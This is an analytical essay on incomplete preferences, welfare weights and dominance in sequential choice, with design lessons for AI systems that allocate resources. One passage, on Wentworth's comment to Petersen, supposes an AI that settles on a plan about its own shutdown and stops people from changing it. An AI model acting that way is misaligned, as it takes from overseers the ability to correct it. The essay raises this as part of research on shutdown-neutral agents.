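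Nobody could detect this from a single toss, because the planner makes only one of the two choices. But over many tosses, average welfare would be close to (6, 11), when it could have been near (7, 12). To prevent this, the planner has to pick one policy beforehand and remember what it would have done after the other result, since a list of refused allocations is not enough.

Comparing whole plans also requires foresight, since hindsight sometimes comes too late. Suppose the planner chooses between A, B and (5, 13) in the first year. All three are permissible, and it chooses (5, 13). In the second year, it can either do nothing or take three units from person 1 to give two to person 2. Every result it can now reach is worse than one it could have had:

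| Second-year decision after choosing (5, 13) | Combined welfare | Better result it could have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | (5, 13) | (7, 12), by choosing A and then making the transfer |
| Make the transfer | (2, 15) | (4, 14), by choosing B and then doing nothing |

The two results in each row have the same weighted total when the weight on person 1 is 1/3, and the better one has a higher total at every other admissible weight. A planner that knew about the transfer in the first year would not have chosen (5, 13), but one that discovers it in the second year sees the loss too late to avoid it.

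This cannot happen after choosing A or B in the first year, because each has the highest total at some admissible weight. Whatever the second year offers, the planner can choose the option with the highest total at a weight where its first choice also had the highest total. No other plan has a higher total at that weight, and the planner can settle any ties by comparing totals at the other weights. The planner needs more foresight if it wants to keep options such as (5, 13), which do not have the highest total at any weight.

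The planner can handle some uncertainty about future menus by treating them as chance events with known probabilities, but it can't do this for offers it has not considered. Even if it knows everything in advance, the number of plans grows quickly. With two options a year, there are more than a million plans for 20 years, and many more if chance determines some of the menus.

Several offices can avoid a joint loss only if they share information about their choices. If one office chooses between A and B and another then chooses between B and C, the second needs to know what the first chose, because if the first chose B, the second must also choose B.

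This can be hard on person 1. Whether the planner chooses for two offices or two years, choosing B twice gives person 1 a total of 8 units and person 2 28. Choosing C the second time would give person 1 four more units, but the rule forbids it because choosing A and then B would have given both people more than B and then C. To be free to choose either option the second time, the planner has to choose A the first time.

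## Whether avoiding dominated outcomes fixes the welfare weights

To avoid drift, a planner has to let its first choice limit its second. Once it has chosen B = (4, 14) over A = (10, 10), it can no longer choose C = (8, 8) over B, because C is worse for everyone than A. When benefits add up over time and the planner can use lotteries, its choices have to fit a single weight, but this doesn't show that it has given up its range of weights or that its ranking has become complete.

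### Choices that fit a single weight

Choosing B over A fits only a weight w on person 1 of at most 0.4, and choosing C over B only a weight of at least 0.6, so no weight supports both choices. Suppose again that the planner chooses between A and B in one year and between B and C in the next, and that the benefits add up:

| Plan | Combined welfare | Admissible weights that support both choices |
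|---|---|---|
| A then B | (14, 24) | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| A then C | (18, 18) | 0.6 to 2/3 |
| B then B | (8, 28) | 1/3 to 0.4 |
| B then C | (12, 22) | none |

The only plan that fits no weight is also the only one that is worse for both people than another plan. A general result explains why. One half of it holds for any menus:

1. Suppose every choice has the highest total on its menu at the same weight w, and w is strictly between 0 and 1.
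2. The total of a sum is the sum of the totals, so no other combination of choices has a higher combined total at w.
3. A combination that gave one person more and the other no less would have a higher total at w, because both people's weights are positive.
4. So no other combination dominates the planner's.

Both weights must be positive because a planner that gave person 2 no weight could choose the option that was worse for her when two options were equally good for person 1.

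The other half says that every undominated sum fits a common weight, and it requires convex menus. A menu is convex if it contains every mixture of the allocations on it. Lotteries make a menu convex if the planner judges them by each person's expected welfare. A fair coin toss between A and B, for example, adds (7, 12) to the menu. The argument is easiest to follow on a graph with one person's welfare on each axis:

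1. If every menu is convex, the set of possible sums is convex too.
2. Take a sum that no other possible sum dominates. Because the set is convex, a straight line can pass through this sum with every other possible sum on the line or below it.
3. The slope of the line gives a pair of weights, neither of them negative, at which this sum has the highest total.
4. Each choice must then have the highest total on its own menu at those weights. Otherwise the planner could replace it and raise the combined total.

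If each menu consists of finitely many allocations and the lotteries between them, such a line always exists with both weights positive. If a menu has a curved edge, an extreme choice may fit only a line with one weight equal to zero.

The weight is also admissible if the planner avoids every sum that is worse by its own ranking. To see this, we can plot each sum's total at weight 1/3 against its total at weight 2/3. One sum is better than another exactly when it is at least as high on both axes and higher on one. The same argument gives a line, which corresponds to a weighted average of the two totals, and any such average is the total at some weight between 1/3 and 2/3.

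The result assumes that the same two people receive the benefits each time. If the second year's choice affected a different pair, choosing A then B would not be better for everybody than choosing B then C, because one person in the second pair would get 4 from B instead of 8 from C.

### Where convexity matters

Without convexity, a planner can avoid dominated outcomes and still choose one that is not optimal under any welfare weight, such as (5, 13) from the earlier menu with A and B. If the planner can use lotteries, it can choose B with 75% probability and A otherwise, which gives expected welfare of (5.5, 13) and so dominates (5, 13).

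A budget can make a menu convex without lotteries. Suppose the planner divides 100 units of money, and each person's welfare is the square root of what they receive. If the planner gives 36 units to person 1 and 64 to person 2, their welfare is (6, 8). This division has the highest weighted total only when w, the weight on person 1, is 3/7, or about 0.43, so this one choice fixes the weight exactly.

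The next year the planner has 400 units and gives 256 to person 1 and 144 to person 2. Their welfare is (16, 12), which is optimal only if person 1's weight is 4/7. Both years' weights are admissible, but combined welfare over the two years is (22, 20). The planner could have made both people better off, at about (22.2, 20.2), by using one weight in both years.

The menus of A, B and C narrow down the weight much less. A planner that chooses A and then B could be using any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, or might not be using a weight at all.

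### Narrowing the weights after each choice

To keep every choice consistent with some weight, the planner can discard the weights that do not support the choices it has made so far. After choosing B over A, it keeps only the weights from 1/3 to 0.4. It must then choose B over C, so it cannot drift.

This policy can be stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the planner has exchanged A for B and can now exchange B for (11, 9.2):

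| Weight on person 1 | A | B | (11, 9.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10 | 10.67 | 9.8 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 10 | 9.92 |
| 2/3 | 10 | 7.33 | 10.4 |

At every weight up to 0.4, B has a higher total than (11, 9.2), so a planner that has narrowed its weights must refuse the exchange. The memory rule allows it. Over the full range of weights, (11, 9.2) is unranked against B and against A, the allocation the planner turned down. Person 1 gets one unit more than under A and person 2 gets 0.8 less, so the two exchanges together do not leave both people worse off.

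The final allocation, (11, 9.2), is consistent with a single weight, since it has the highest weighted total of the three whenever w is above about 0.44. A planner with a fixed weight of 1/2 and enough foresight would accept B to reach it. Exchanging A for B therefore does not commit a planner to a low weight on person 1 if B is only a step toward another allocation.

The case for narrowing is stronger, though, if benefits add up across years. Suppose the planner chooses B over A in the first year and (11, 9.2) over B in the second, for a total of (15, 23.2). None of the other three plans is better for both people. But with lotteries, the planner could choose A with 95% probability in the first year and B with 80% probability in the second. The expected total is then (15.1, 23.24), which is slightly more for both people.

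Repetition has the same effect as lotteries. If the planner faces this pair of menus 20 times, it can choose A over B 19 times and B over (11, 9.2) 16 times. Person 1 then gets 2 more units in total, and person 2 gets 0.8 more, than if the planner had always chosen B over A and (11, 9.2) over B.

A theorem of Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman shows that the sum of many menus is nearly convex, so for any undominated sum there is a weight at which its total falls only slightly short of the highest possible. If the menus are of limited size, this shortfall stays below a fixed limit however many decisions the planner makes, and the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero. Over a long series of decisions for the same people, a planner that avoids dominated sums will choose much as a planner with a fixed weight would.

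Narrowing makes the result depend on the order of decisions. A planner that first chooses B over A must later choose B over C, but if it first chooses C over B, it must later choose A over B. If the first decision is about a small grant and the later ones are about a national budget, the choice about the grant determines how the planner divides the budget. A planner that expects many decisions could instead pick a weight at the start, after considering them all.

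### Wentworth and Lorell's contract

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them. Wentworth had defended the opposite view four years earlier. He described such an agent as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and a veto, and he saw nothing wrong with the committee refusing some trades in both directions.

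Their example is a pizza that John and David have to share. Each can veto any change of topping:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy. If they have a mushroom pizza, John vetoes a change to anchovy. If they have an anchovy pizza, David vetoes a change to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell propose that they sign a contract before any offers arrive, in which each gives up his veto. Some mushroom pizzas then become anchovy, and some anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. If the two changes happen equally often, the net effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both prefer.

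The planner's weights of 1/3 and 2/3 correspond to the committee's two members, David and John. At 1/3, the planner ranks B first, then A, then C, which matches David's order of anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. At 2/3, it ranks A first, then C, then B, which matches John's order of pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy.

Suppose the planner has a 25% chance of holding C, which it can exchange for B, and a 75% chance of holding B, which it can exchange for A. If it makes an exchange only when the new allocation is better, it refuses both offers, and expected welfare is (5, 12.5). Accepting both would raise person 1's expected welfare to 8.5 but lower person 2's to 11.

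Wentworth and Lorell use randomisation to deal with such unequal chances. The planner can always agree to swap C for B, and agree to swap B for A with a probability of one third. The chance of B is still 75%, but the other 25% now goes to A instead of C. Each person's expected welfare rises by half a unit, to (5.5, 13). This policy fits a weight of exactly 0.4, at which A and B are tied and the planner may choose between them at random.

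They call preferences strongly incomplete if one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both, as B is against A and C. They argue that when preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract shifts probability from a worse option to a better one. Otherwise, any remaining gaps can be treated as ties, and a single utility scale represents the preferences. They conclude that only agents without strongly incomplete preferences have no incentive to change.

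Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an intuitive sketch and point out its weaknesses. The committee members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. That makes sense if a designer, or a process such as evolution, sets an agent's preferences in advance and the agent later acts without foresight. The members also need to agree on how likely each offer is, though bets between them might help if they disagree.

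Elliott Thornley, who proposed the memory rule, replied in a comment on the post that the losses come from the veto rule, not from the gaps. An agent that looks ahead will give up mushroom for anchovy if it knows it can then trade anchovy for pepperoni. An agent that doesn't know about the later offer may miss out, but it can't notice the loss and so has no reason to change its preferences.

He also points out that filling a gap in its preferences doesn't always help an agent without foresight. Suppose the agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. There is a 50% chance that choosing B would have led to an offer of A+, and a 50% chance that choosing A would have led to an offer of B+. The agent misses an improved version of what it has with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 50% whatever p is. A firm preference between A and B can reduce this probability only if one offer is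 more likely than the other. If A+ has a 60% chance, always choosing B reduces the probability to 40%, but the agent then never gets A or B+, so the change isn't clearly an improvement.

Thornley's reply shows that a planner can do without the veto rule and still keep the gaps in its ranking. But in the example with chances of 25% and 75%, the planner receives only one offer, so looking further ahead in a series of exchanges doesn't help. The planner has to compare whole policies before it knows which offer it will get.

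### Decision trees with many chance events

Wentworth answered that even an agent that plans ahead usually doesn't know which trades it will be able to make. He thinks small decision trees with known offers model realistic environments poorly, and that one could add random events to them. A critic of incomplete preferences can then argue that an agent facing many possible offers must fill the gaps in its preferences in advance or risk a worse result.

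Thornley replies that the agent can predict what it would do after each chance event and treat its present options as lotteries. Suppose a planner that takes B has a 50% chance of later being offered A+ = (10.5, 10.5) in exchange, and would accept. Taking B then gives expected welfare of (7.25, 12.25). Its weighted total is 10.58 at weight 1/3 and 8.92 at weight 2/3, compared with 10 for A at both weights, so the two options are unranked and the planner may take either. An agent can apply this method to a decision tree of any size without ever choosing a lottery it considers worse than another available one.

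The method avoids worse policies, but it leaves far fewer policies to choose from than the gaps in the ranking might suggest. Expected welfare is a sum in which each menu counts in proportion to its probability, so the common-weight result also applies to policies. Suppose chance will select one of 20 menus. Each contains two unranked allocations, one better for person 1 and the other for person 2, and the weight that makes their weighted totals equal differs from menu to menu. Only 21 of the 1,048,576 ways to choose one option from every menu fit a single weight. If the planner can use lotteries, it can replace any of the other policies with one that is better for both people.

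The objection is therefore right that if the planner judges policies by expected welfare, its choices after different chance events must all be consistent with a single weight. But the objection is wrong that the planner must first come to regard one allocation in each pair as better, because all 21 policies are unranked against one another and the planner may pick any of them.

A planner that rejects only stochastically dominated policies has more freedom. In the earlier coin example, if the chance of heads is 55%, this planner can choose "B if heads, C if tails", even though no single weight supports both choices.

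### What was permissible and what the planner chose

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen discusses a related worry that he calls trammelling. An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality, his rule for choosing among plans, might gradually lose its freedom until it behaves like an agent with complete preferences.

Petersen's reply uses Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require and those the agent actually makes. Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict that it will end up there. That doesn't show that the mule prefers the hay, since it could have set off towards the water. Likewise, a planner that has set out for B will keep refusing C, but it could permissibly have chosen A at the start.

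Wentworth objected in a comment on Petersen's post that this only moves the trammelling to the first moment. He was interested in AI systems that would not try to cause or prevent their own shutdown. A system might at first find both shutting down and staying on permissible, then choose a plan that leads to one of them and stop people from changing it. He thought the system's actual behaviour matters more for this purpose than what was permissible before it chose.

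Petersen answered that choosing B from a menu of A, A+ and B does not mean the agent prefers B to A+, because it might choose A+ from the same menu next time. For the planner, choosing B once and A+ another time fits a weight of 0.35, at which A+ and B are tied. To rule out a tie, the planner would have to choose B over A+ on one occasion, which requires a weight of at most 0.35, and A over B on another, which requires a weight of at least 0.4.

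If benefits add across decisions, those two choices give (14, 24), whereas A+ and then B would have given (14.5, 24.5). So within a single series of decisions that the planner foresees, choices that would reveal a gap in its ranking also leave everyone worse off than necessary. An observer who sees only efficient choices cannot tell this planner from one with an exact welfare weight. The two planners differ in what else they could have chosen, and in how they might choose in a separate series for other people.

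### When new options appear

Petersen also considers agents that are unaware of part of the decision tree. Such an agent reaches what it thought was a final outcome and discovers another choice there. He proves that if the tree has no chance events and the discovery adds no new outcomes, the agent can still choose any of the outcomes that were originally acceptable.

Discovering a new outcome can settle a choice that the planner's ranking leaves open. Suppose the planner knows only about A and B, chooses B, and then learns it can exchange B for C, which is worse than A. Petersen extends his rule so that an agent never picks an outcome if it knows it could have had a better one earlier. The planner must therefore keep B, even though B and C are unranked and it never planned to refuse C.

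He shows that this process has limits when preferences are transitive and there are no chance events. Whatever the agent discovers, it can still choose any of the options that are unranked against each other and not worse than any other option. It can therefore choose either A or B until something better than one of them appears.

Another of his results gives a minimum number of options that must remain open. If the options fall into families, so that two options are comparable if and only if they belong to the same family, then at least as many options stay open as there are families. Among A, B and C, A and C form one family and B forms another, so at least two options stay open.

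This second result requires comparability to be transitive, and the planner's ranking meets that condition only on small menus. The condition fails once we add D = (2, 2), which is worse than both A and B, because A and B are each comparable with D but not with each other. The options then no longer divide into families. The result suits agents whose options come in different kinds that can't be compared at all. A range of weights produces a different sort of gap, which a large enough gain for everyone always closes.

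Petersen acknowledges that his reply for fully aware agents is a conceptual argument, not a theorem, and that his results for unaware agents leave out chance events. He assumes neither that benefits add up nor that the agent can mix its options, so his limits are compatible with the common-weight result. He thinks agents will not fully complete their preferences, and that the useful question is whether the gaps that matter for a given purpose survive.

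### A dominance argument that involves no sequence

All these arguments concern what an agent does over a series of choices or possible events. The paper by Tarsney and colleagues, also circulated as *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, argues against the incomplete ranking itself. Because it uses a single comparison between two lotteries, an agent can't avoid the problem by remembering past choices or sticking to a plan. The argument relies on the conflict described earlier between Personal Good, which compares each person's chances, and Negative Dominance, which compares the possible outcomes.

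The planner avoids that conflict while it has only two people to consider, but not with four. Suppose there are two towns, each with a person 1 and a person 2, and the planner uses the same weights in both and adds the totals. A fair coin determines the allocations:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | A in the north, B in the south | B in the north, A in the south |
| Second | A+ in the north, A in the south | B in both |

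The second lottery gives everyone in the south the same chances as the first and gives everyone in the north better chances, so Personal Good implies that it is better than the first. Each outcome of the first lottery has a total of 20.67 at weight 1/3 and 17.33 at weight 2/3. In the second lottery, the outcome with A+ and A has a total of 20.5 at both weights, and the outcome with B in both towns has a total of 21.33 at 1/3 and 14.67 at 2/3. Neither of these is better than an outcome of the first lottery, because each has a lower total at one of the weights. Negative Dominance therefore implies that the second lottery is not better than the first.

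Tarsney and colleagues prove that such conflicts arise whenever two distributions are what they call strongly incomparable. Two distributions are strongly incomparable if replacing one with the other in some group, while everyone else's life stays the same, always produces an outcome that is unranked against the original. A and B meet this condition for the planner because its ranking depends only on the differences between allocations. The proof also assumes that two unranked outcomes can remain unranked when one is made slightly better or worse, and that the ranking applies to the simple lotteries in the example.

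They argue that if outcomes are completely ranked, most lotteries are too. They show this for lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities, which can be divided into equally likely states. They first replace the people in each state with different people, keeping each outcome equally good, and then move everyone into one state, leaving the others empty. Comparing two lotteries then amounts to comparing two large populations. This reduction needs further assumptions, such as transitivity, stochastic dominance and the possibility of equally good outcomes with different people.

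The planner responds by rejecting Negative Dominance. The second lottery's expected total is a quarter of a unit higher at every weight, even though neither of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first. Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker principle that allows the second lottery to be better. On this principle, one lottery can be better than another only if, on every admissible completion, at least one of its outcomes is better than some outcome of the other. The second lottery meets this condition because B in both towns is ahead at every weight below 0.4, and A+ with A is ahead at every weight above 0.35.

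Rejecting Negative Dominance is a problem for some defenders of gaps, because it also means rejecting the stronger principle, which Bales and colleagues accept, of comparing lotteries only state by state. But Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge that Personal Good and Negative Dominance conflict even without gaps when the possible population has no upper limit. They describe a lottery that creates one person with welfare −1, or one person with +1 and two with −1, or three with +1 and four with −1, and so on. Each possibility is two thirds as likely as the one before. Everyone who might exist has a two-in-three chance of +1 if they exist, yet the total is certain to be −1. Reversing all the signs gives everyone worse chances and guarantees a total of +1.

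They also raise the possibility that the value of outcomes is more basic than the value of lotteries. If so, it would be odd for principles about lotteries to settle whether an artist's life is better than a banker's.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, shows that an agent with incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options cannot satisfy both Negative Dominance and Independence, the principle that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportions does not change how they compare. Lederman develops a theory that gives up Independence. But the planner satisfies Independence because it calculates expected totals, so the obvious principle for it to give up is again Negative Dominance.

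At most, the argument of Tarsney and colleagues shows that the ranking has no gaps. The planner cannot infer from it whether A or B is better, or which weight to use.

### Acting on a weight without believing it correct

A planner can use a weight of 1/2 for a series of decisions and still hold that every weight from 1/3 to 2/3 is reasonable. It loses nothing by its own ranking, because every plan the weight recommends was already permissible. Thornley accepts this point about agents with incomplete preferences in general, and he regards the fact that they don't object to completing their preferences as an unsolved problem for his use of such agents.

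Believing that 1/2 is the correct weight is a much stronger commitment than acting on it. It implies that A is better than B, and that an official who chose B over A using a weight of 0.39 made a mistake. The planner would need evidence or an argument for that claim. Avoiding waste provides neither, since a weight of 0.39 avoids it just as well. A planner that only acts on the weight can say that the official made a reasonable choice, but that all its own decisions for the same people have to be consistent with each other.

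Acting on a weight is arbitrary in that the planner selects one reasonable weight over another. The exact figure often makes no difference. In the two-year example, any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 leads to A and then B. But near either end of that range, a small change matters a great deal to the people affected. In a single choice between A and B, person 1 gets 10 units if the weight is 0.41 and only 4 if it is 0.39.

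A planner that draws a weight at random to avoid picking one can leave everyone worse off in expectation. Suppose it draws a weight uniformly from the range and uses it in both years. It has a 20% chance of choosing B both times, a 60% chance of choosing A and then B, and a 20% chance of choosing A and then C. Expected combined welfare is (13.6, 23.6), compared with (14, 24) if the planner had adopted a weight of 1/2.

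## What an AI allocating resources over time would need

An AI system that allocates money, medicine or housing may make thousands of decisions for the same people. To avoid drifting into outcomes that are worse for everyone, it needs either a record of its past choices or a welfare weight fixed in advance. Its designers also have to decide what it should do when the record fails or when someone else controls which options it is offered.

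### What to record

If each allocation replaces the last, the system can follow the memory rule, which forbids choosing any allocation worse than one it has turned down. With two people, it needs to store only two numbers for each rejected allocation, the weighted totals at the two ends of the range of weights. A system that has rejected A = (10, 10), B = (4, 14) and C = (8, 8) can delete C, which is worse than A, but must keep A and B.

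The list grows whenever the system rejects an allocation that it can't rank against the others. Rounding the totals limits the list's length. If all totals lie between 0 and 20 and the system rounds them to the nearest tenth, it never needs more than 201 records. This is because there are only 201 possible totals at a weight of 1/3, and if two records have the same total at that weight, the system can delete the one with the lower total at a weight of 2/3.

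If benefits add up, the system can record which weights support all its choices so far, since it cannot detect the loss from running totals. For two people, these weights always form an interval, so the record takes two numbers however many decisions the system makes. The system does need running totals when the value of a benefit depends on what the person already has, for example under a rule that favours whoever has received least.

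| Kind of decision | What the system records | How the record grows |
|---|---|---|
| Each allocation replaces the last | Rejected allocations, except those worse than another on the list | With each rejection it can't rank against the others |
| Benefits add up | Weights that support every choice so far, or one fixed weight | Stays at two numbers, or one |
| Benefits add up, and past benefits affect the value of new ones | Each person's running total | The totals rise with every decision |
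| Chance determines the menu | The policy chosen beforehand, or one fixed weight | With the number of possible menus, or not at all |

Some existing allocation rules use fixed weights. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes simulations of hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers. One policy ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. Once somebody has set the penalty, the rule ranks every patient. The researchers identified the dominated policies and left the choice among the others to the policy community.

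Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot recognise a gap. An agent that maximises a single score always finds one option better or the two equal. Another common method lists every option that no alternative beats on one objective without doing worse on another, but the list doesn't distinguish gaps from ties. A system with a range of weights can distinguish them by comparing totals at both ends of the range, if somebody supplies the range. Wang also worries that a system that recognises a gap can still only pick arbitrarily unless its designers let it modify its own objectives. The system doesn't need to modify them if a public body chooses the weight.

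### Why the present state is not enough

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a policy is Markovian if it depends only on the present state. When a system holds B and is considering C, it may accept C if it started with B, but should refuse if it gave up A to get B. The present state is the same in both cases, so a Markovian policy has to treat them alike. A Markovian policy that accepts each exchange half the time goes from A to C in a quarter of runs.

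A Markovian policy can avoid drift by using a fixed weight or by accepting only exchanges for something better. But a fixed weight decides in advance every comparison missing from the ranking, and accepting only improvements leaves person 1 with 4 units if the system happens to start with B. A system needs memory to avoid drift while keeping the choices its ranking leaves open.

Changing the reward doesn't help if the reward also depends only on the present state and action. In such a problem, some Markovian policy is always optimal, so the reward can never make remembering A strictly better than forgetting it. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that memory can be necessary even without gaps. His example is an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work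 0.3, but the value of play halves with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by only 10%. Adding the two gives:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up with the worst of the four plans. Pitis proves that this problem is general. If objectives may have different discount rates, no Markovian way of combining them can at once satisfy the axioms of expected utility, keep today's plans consistent with tomorrow's preferences, and treat options as equal whenever they are equal on every objective.

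His solution is to store one extra number per objective and multiply that objective's weight by its discount factor after each step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, and playing one more day first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working as planned.

This solution can require weights outside the planner's admissible range. Suppose person 1's benefits lose half their value each year and person 2's lose 10%, and the planner starts with equal weights. To keep to its original plan, the planner must give person 1 a weight of 0.36 after one year and 0.24 after two. The second weight is below its minimum of 1/3.

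Pitis also worries that consistency lets the first decision-maker control all later ones. He suggests gradually replacing the inherited weights with current ones. In an example where preferences shift over ten steps, this can preserve 3.163 of the 3.200 the first decision-maker could have had. But gradual change doesn't prevent drift. If the weight on person 1 rises slowly from 0.39 to 0.61, the planner can choose B over A early on and C over B much later.

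### Remembering what people have received

Fairness between people can require memory too. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to divide 80,000 vaccine doses equally between two countries. One sends 20,000 a month to the first country for two months, then the same to the second. The other sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Under the first plan, the second country gets no vaccine until the third month, so judging the plan's fairness requires knowing the history of deliveries as well as the final totals.

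Alamdari and colleagues add a memory to the state so that a standard learning method can take the history into account. They prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the measure of how people are doing has finitely many values and a machine with finitely many states can compute its current value. A list of rejected allocations drawn from a fixed, finite set meets this condition. Running totals that can grow forever do not, though they fit in a finite memory if the number of decisions is limited.

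In one experiment, a simulated shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps and gives it to one of five customers, who may or may not be at the counter. The most successful learner stored how many doughnuts each customer had received and trained on what would have happened if the past totals had been different. It also did best in a simulation of lending to two groups. An agent that had to learn what to remember did better than some agents with explicit totals, so storing the right information doesn't guarantee that a system will learn to use it well.

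Running totals can even cause drift if the system doesn't look ahead. Suppose it always chooses the option with the highest Nash welfare so far, which is the product of people's totals, and person 1 already has 12 units while person 2 has none:

1. Choosing between A and B, the system takes B. The totals become (16, 14), with a product of 224, whereas A would have given (22, 10), with a product of 220.
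2. Person 2 receives 30 units from elsewhere, which brings the totals to (16, 44).
3. Choosing between B and C, the system takes C. The totals become (24, 52), with a product of 1,248, whereas B would have given (20, 58), with a product of 1,160.

If the system had chosen A and then B, the totals would have been (26, 54), two units more for each person. Nash welfare gave it a complete ranking of the options in each menu, but it still reached the worse outcome because the weight it implicitly gave each person changed with the totals.

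Exact totals also become harder to learn from as decisions accumulate. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) shows that the number of possible totals grows with the number of decisions, and that the number of combinations of totals grows exponentially with the number of people. If two people can each receive up to 14 units in each of 1,000 decisions, whole-unit records allow about 196 million combinations. Kumar and Yeoh propose reducing the remembered total by a fixed percentage at each step. If the system keeps 90% of it each time, the total never exceeds 140, and there are only about 20,000 combinations. In their experiments, agents with discounted totals learned fair policies over long periods where agents with exact totals failed.

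Gradually forgetting old inequalities is reasonable if they matter less than recent ones, but gradually forgetting rejected options is dangerous. Suppose the system reduced the remembered welfare in A by 10% after every decision. After three decisions it would remember A as (7.29, 7.29) and could accept C, so anyone who wanted it to accept C would only have to wait until then.

### Losses that nobody foresaw

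Suppose the system gives up A for B, and then the supplier of B goes bankrupt, leaving only (9, 9) and (8, 8). The memory rule forbids both, so a system that uses it instead of Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality needs an explicit exception. A safer exception keeps the record and allows any option that nothing on the current menu beats. If the system erased the record instead, anyone able to cause a disruption could start the exchanges again.

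The rule can also fail when it still allows some options. If the remaining options are (9, 9) and (3, 15), it forbids (9, 9) for being worse than A but allows (3, 15), which is unranked against both A and B. Person 1 then gets 3 units instead of 9 because the system once turned down A, even though it did so expecting to provide B. To make an exception here, the system has to record what it expected from each choice as well as what it rejected.

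Surprises matter because Thornley's proof that the memory rule never makes an agent act against its preferences assumes that the agent knows its future offers. He later became less convinced that this assumption is reasonable for predicting what advanced artificial agents will do. His doubt was prompted by an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a gap between X and Z. It may choose Z over X, then pay a penny to exchange Z for Y and another to exchange Y for X. It ends up with X and two pence less than if it had chosen X at once. An agent that foresaw the offers would choose X. The planner's transitive ranking rules out this pattern, but the planner could still fail to foresee its offers.

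### Copies without shared records

Many copies of an AI system can run at once. Like the two offices described earlier, a copy that chooses between A and B and another that chooses between B and C may together provide (12, 22) instead of (14, 24). How often this happens depends on how the copies settle gaps:

| How each copy chooses | Chance of the dominated result |
|---|---|
| Tosses its own coin | 25% |
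| Draws its own weight evenly from 1/3 to 2/3 | 4% |
| Uses the same fixed weight as the other copy | 0% |

The copies don't need to communicate if they share a weight, but they do if they share a record. If both copies read the record before either writes to it, each sees an empty list. To prevent this, the first copy to decide must lock the record until it has entered its choice, which slows a system that handles many requests.

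### A proposer who controls the offers

An outsider can exploit the gaps in the ranking without leading the system to a dominated outcome. Suppose the system holds A, and an organisation representing person 2 repeatedly offers to exchange it for B. The memory rule allows the exchange every time, since B is not worse than A. If the system tosses a coin to decide each time, there is about a 97% chance that it accepts by the fifth offer. Once it accepts, the organisation stops making offers, and person 1 is left with 4 units.

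A fixed weight works better than treating the system's first refusal of B as final, because the organisation could get around that refusal by offering (3.99, 14.01), which is technically a new allocation. With a fixed weight, the system ends up with the highest weighted total among the allocations offered, provided it can accept any new offer whatever it currently holds. The order of the offers then affects only ties. A proposer can still avoid offering A, so the system also needs a way to ask for alternatives or get offers from several sources.

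### Would a capable system avoid losses anyway?

An advanced AI might not solve these problems for itself, even though losing resources would interfere with almost any goal. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines an argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility. A summary by Riley Harris divides the argument into three claims, all of which Bales rejects: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do.

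The running example supports his doubts about the second and third claims. A planner can follow the memory rule through a series of exchanges without ranking A against B, so it can avoid the loss without maximising anything. And we can know that a planner maximises expected welfare with *some* admissible weight without knowing whether person 1 will get 10 units or 4. As for the first claim, even a system that protects its own resources has no automatic reason to notice a loss to the people it serves, so designers have to test for drift.

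### Can forced choices reveal a gap?

Most evidence on language models' preferences comes from forced choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, requiring them to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders. Larger models chose more consistently, and in the largest, less than 1% of the sampled triples formed preference cycles.

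Mazeika and colleagues treat this greater decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete. But a system that settles every gap in its preferences in the same arbitrary way also looks decisive. When models were indecisive, they often chose the same letter regardless of which outcome it stood for. For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference.

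These answers are equally consistent with a gap, because a large enough improvement closes many gaps. A better test would offer a small improvement, such as $3,100. If the model were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose the $3,100 in both orders. If it still always answered "A", while reliably choosing $3,100 over $3,000, that would suggest a gap.

The statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues fit to the answers could fit well even if there were gaps, because it gives every outcome its own average utility and its own variance. Suppose the car and $3,000 both have an average of 0, and $3,100 has an average of 1. If the standard deviation is 0.3 for each sum of money and 10 for the car, the model predicts that $3,100 will be chosen over $3,000 in 99% of comparisons but over the car in only 54%. A large variance can therefore produce the same pattern as a gap.

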